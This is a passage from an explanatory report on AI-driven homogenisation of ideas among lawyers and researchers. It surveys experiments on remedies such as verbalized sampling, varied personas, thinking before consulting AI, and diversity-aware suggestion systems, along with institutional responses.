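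To check the estimate further, the researchers should look at earlier years to see whether the two groups were already moving apart. If the first group's number had been falling by four more per year than the other's, the apparent effect would be the continuation of an old trend. A random draw makes this unlikely, but it is a much bigger worry when organisations decide when to adopt a tool.

Chance could also produce a difference of four. To test this, the researchers can repeatedly reshuffle the offices into two imaginary groups and count how often a loss at least as large appears. Four offices are too few for this test, because there are only six ways to choose the two that get early access, and even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in six. Counting thousands of briefs from those four offices would not solve this problem.

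When the waiting offices get the assistant, their number should fall too. If it doesn't, something else about the first year may have caused the difference.

Lawyers in the waiting offices might use a chatbot on their own, or copy cases from other offices' briefs. Either would make the effect look smaller than it is. Laboratory experiments can prevent this. Ashkinaze and colleagues, for example, kept AI ideas from reaching their control group even indirectly. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a platform that disabled the assistant outside each team's assigned period, and all 2,124 queries fell within those periods. A law office can't control its staff so tightly, but it can record which tools they use.

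The researchers should also pool both groups' briefs. If the assistant led its users to cases that the waiting offices never cited, the combined effective number could reach 73, even though each group's own number had fallen. A profession halfway through adopting a tool could therefore look unusually diverse, then narrow sharply when the rest adopt it.

The Irish trial could not measure any of this, because it randomised which cases had online summaries, and every judge could read them. A staggered trial would also have to follow what happens to clients, because overlooking four cases matters little if all four were bad law.

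### What researchers have tested

Most tests of remedies use small creative tasks, such as inventing products or writing stories. None of the tests below involved practising lawyers or scientists using the remedy in their own work.

| Remedy | Effect on collective range | Effect on quality | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | Wider in AI output | Slight loss with the basic version | AI models, with crowd workers judging variety |
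| Story ideas from varied AI personas | No narrowing found | Not measured | Online recruits |
| Varied personas plus a revision step | Wider than people's in AI output | Not measured | AI models and online recruits |
| Own idea first, then an AI rewrite | Narrower | Gain | Online recruits |
| Own idea first, then questions from AI | Wider than with a rewrite | Gain | Online recruits |
| AI only after the team's own search | No clear gain | No clear gain | Students |
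| Coordinated suggestions for a community | Wider in AI output | Almost no loss of fit, as rated by AI | AI models using researchers' profiles |
| Several models | Slightly wider in AI output | Unclear | AI models |

A remedy for narrowing can be worth using even if it slightly lowers the average quality of ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* points out that product development depends on the best idea, which improves with the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. For example, if the scores of 20 ideas follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the best idea will typically score about 59. If a remedy lowers the average to 48 but raises the standard deviation to 7, the best will typically score about 61. The gain matters only if someone can recognise the best idea, which is often difficult in law and alignment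 research.

### Asking for several answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple change to prompts, such as asking a model for five jokes about coffee, each with an estimate of its probability, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that typicality bias does less harm with this kind of prompt, because the most typical list of answers with probabilities resembles the whole spread of what the model has learned. Models asked to name a US state kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution, its probabilities came close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

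In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, as measured by embedding distance. Crowd workers also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five answers, and asking for their probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did no better overall than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of them in up to 100 attempts when asked only for answers, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. With a different pair of prompts, it gave 76% without probabilities and 78% with them.

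The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. In larger models, versions where the model reasoned first or gave its answers over several turns avoided this loss. Another AI model scored the answers, so these results don't establish what an expert would think of them.

It is also unclear how much the method would widen the range of ideas across users. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each request in batches of five. If all six batches had contained the same five unrelated answers, 83% of the pairs of answers would still have differed. The diversity score would look high even though six users, each given one batch, would have only five ideas between them. If every user then chose the answer with the highest probability, they could all end up with the same one.

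Other researchers doubt that small changes in wording are enough. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* tried different prompts and sampling settings on book reviews and code, but they did not solve the problem. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods for diversifying a few answers start repeating themselves long before someone on a long search has learned enough to choose. It proposes a different way of generating text that is meant to keep producing new concepts. Researchers who explore a question for years might need such a method, though a lawyer who wants five grounds of appeal may not.

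### Different starting points

Deng and colleagues tried to give AI sessions some of the variety that people get from knowing different things. In one condition, each session received a different persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, and wrote ten ideas for fitness products from that person's point of view. The researchers counted how many combinations of fitness area, customer need and product type the ideas covered. Ninety-nine people covered 208 combinations, and 99 ordinary GPT-4o sessions covered 89. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised the AI total to 164, and personas based on randomly chosen ordinary people raised it to 208, matching the human group.

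Famous innovators probably helped less because the model associates them with similar things. But even ordinary personas narrowed the range of ideas within each session. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them. In samples of 83, personas with this revision step covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people. A similar procedure did not help people, who covered 184 combinations when they used it.

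The methods ranked in the same order with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol. Revision added less when the model wrote one idea at a time, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Deng and colleagues also leave open how the methods affect novelty, feasibility and usefulness. An ink chemist's perspective may suggest an unusual exercise product, but it is less likely to suggest a valid defence to an eviction. Personas for legal research would have to differ in ways that matter to the law, as a tenant organiser, a bankruptcy lawyer and a judge do.

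In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, but drew the AI story ideas from ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and styles of thinking. Story similarity was 0.5 points lower among writers who could see one AI idea than among unaided writers, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.4 to +0.4. This interval excludes a rise as large as the 0.9 points in the original experiment.

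Wan and Kalman's experiment is the most direct evidence that varied suggestions can prevent narrowing among users, but it included only 97 stories. One analysis found that stories became significantly more varied with one AI idea, but a more cautious analysis did not. The experiment also had no group that received ordinary AI ideas. It used a newer model than Doshi and Hauser did, so the personas may not explain the whole difference between the experiments.

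Assigning topics also made the proposals of Zhong and colleagues' research agents more varied. In the field of automated research, human papers covered 200 kinds of task. An equal number of proposals from agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 when the agents worked on their own, 39 when they could see which tasks and methods were common, 125 when they were assigned topics, and 192 when they could also read one another's proposals. But this wider coverage barely increased how often the agents' ideas matched later human papers.

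### Thinking before asking

Experts could protect their own ideas by thinking about a problem before they consult an assistant. *Timing Matters* (2025) found that people who used a language model from the start had ideas more like the model's than people who first thought alone did. Those who thought first also felt more ownership of their ideas and more confidence in their creativity. However, similarity to the model is an indirect measure of the range of ideas across a group, because people's ideas can differ from the model's and still resemble one another.

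How the AI responds to a person's first idea also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, 486 people looked for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some wrote a short idea of their own before GPT-4.1 rewrote it. The rewriting raised quality by 0.55 standard deviations compared with no AI, according to raters from the car industry, but it made the ideas more alike, so writing an idea first did little to prevent narrowing. In a sample of 20 of these conversations, 90% of the participants accepted the AI's version without developing it further.

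People's ideas became more varied when the AI asked them questions, and the quality of their ideas rose by 0.36 standard deviations. This approach took more mental effort, which may limit how often busy experts would choose it. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supported the main findings.

Delaying access to AI can also reduce its benefit. Huang and colleagues gave 148 teams of three students 15 minutes to search for product ideas, 15 minutes to select and develop them, and ten minutes for a final review. Expert raters gave average scores of 4.88 to teams with AI during the search, 4.52 to teams with AI only during selection, and 4.39 to teams without AI. The gain from late access over no access was small enough that it could be due to chance. Submissions from teams with late access were no more similar to other teams' work than those from teams with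 early access, but this doesn't show that waiting preserved variety.

Teams that got AI late kept only 11% of the ideas they had before using it in their final submissions, compared with 32% of earlier ideas for teams that never had AI. Teams with early access wrote down fewer ideas of their own, an average of 1.3 instead of 3.9, though they had about 20 ideas in total to choose from. A laboratory that wants to keep independent hypotheses should therefore record them before anyone opens the assistant, then compare them with the AI's suggestions instead of letting those suggestions replace them.

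Organisations that judge such work with AI may not notice when bad timing makes it worse. The experts rated early teams 0.59 standard deviations above late teams, while ratings from a panel of ten language models showed no difference.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* recommends that people first form ideas in their native language, then use AI to refine them. The car experiment suggests that refinement needs care, because it was the rewriting that made the ideas more alike. The recommendation also comes from a study of short metaphors and may not apply to a legal brief or a research plan.

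### Several models or coordinated suggestions

Consulting several models seems to help only a little, since pooling models closed about a third of the gap in breadth between AI research ideas and human papers. Legal databases overlapped much less in Mart's tests, so a second database may add more than a second chatbot. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes software that chooses a model for each question, because the model with the most varied answers differs by question. But *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) warns that additional assistants can distract people or increase their mental load.

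A single system could instead give different people different suggestions on purpose. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* tests a method called DivAlign, which builds a profile of each researcher from a biography and up to 15 publications, and generates several research directions to suit that person. A language model scores how well each direction fits. The system then assigns directions one at a time, choosing the researcher $r$ and direction $d$ with the highest value of

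$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \operatorname{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $A$ is the fit, $S$ is the set of directions the system has already assigned, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for resembling the closest of them. Suppose one direction has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to a direction a colleague has received, and another has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, their values are 0.71 and 0.74, so the system chooses the second direction, which fits slightly less well but is more distinctive.

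When each of 95 AI researchers' profiles was matched with its best-fitting research direction, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. DivAlign lowered that similarity to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the fit. Shuffling directions among researchers would not work as well. In a pilot with 24 researchers, average fit fell from 0.765 to 0.594 when the model scored directions against other people's profiles.

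This remedy directly targets collective range, but its success depends on a language model's judgement of fit. The 95 researchers didn't have to accept the suggestions or carry them out. A real system would also need a record of what it had suggested to everyone else, which favours one large provider and could reveal confidential plans. If rival assistants each gave their own users different suggestions, those suggestions could still overlap between assistants.

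### What institutions could do

Individual experts have little reason to make these efforts if they get most of the benefit from the easy answer and their field suffers most of the harm. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* concludes that incentives can spread homogenisation even where people know it harms the group. Funders, journals and professional bodies are better placed to pay for variety.

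Hao, Evans and colleagues call for support for neglected questions and the collection of new kinds of data. Proposals in the University of Chicago's summary of their work include incentives to study areas with little data, and AI systems that explore instead of optimising. Funders already support some neglected subjects, but nobody appears to have tested whether this counteracts narrowing caused by AI. AlphaFold provides some indirect evidence that it could, since new structure predictions drew biologists to less-studied proteins. Scientists' use of AI seems to follow data more than funding priorities, so paying for a data set may do more than announcing a priority. Several modest data sets would probably spread researchers more widely than one large one, which could draw too many of them to the same subject.

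Tools that rank findings by surprise are still only a proposal. Evans's group suggests using predictive models to show scientists the results the models rated unlikely. Surprise could be measured as the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a result. In base 2, a result with a probability of one half scores 1, and a result with a probability of one in a hundred scores 6.6. But mistakes can also score high, and if a list of 60 unexpected results contains ten discoveries and 50 faulty measurements, scientists will spend most of their time on the faults. A single ranking could also lead everyone to study the same anomaly, so different groups would need different models or different parts of the list.

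Another proposal that has not been directly tested is to disclose how tools rank sources. This would help lawyers notice that a tool favours frequently cited cases, for example, but might not change what they do. A list of popular topics made little difference to Zhong and colleagues' agents, though people might respond differently. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, warning people after every answer that the AI might be wrong or incomplete cut the share of their text that closely matched its output from 65% to 47%, without a clear change in quality. But the warning did not explain any ranking, and people who use less AI text do not necessarily consider more ideas. Companies could more usefully publish how often their tools show each source, because outsiders could then calculate the effective number of sources without knowing the ranking formula.

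A profession could also keep some groups off the shared tools, or give them different ones. Experimenters routinely do this with control groups, and in O'Brien and colleagues' simulations, a community in which only half the scientists had a personalised AI sometimes did best. No profession seems to have tried it as a lasting policy. The groups would work somewhat more slowly, and they would still read papers that other people had written with AI. They would need some independence from one another, because Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants became more alike when they saw only human ideas. Rotating the groups would share the burden, as a staggered introduction already does. Offices still waiting for the assistant keep another way of finding cases in use, and their work can show what the assistant's users may be missing.
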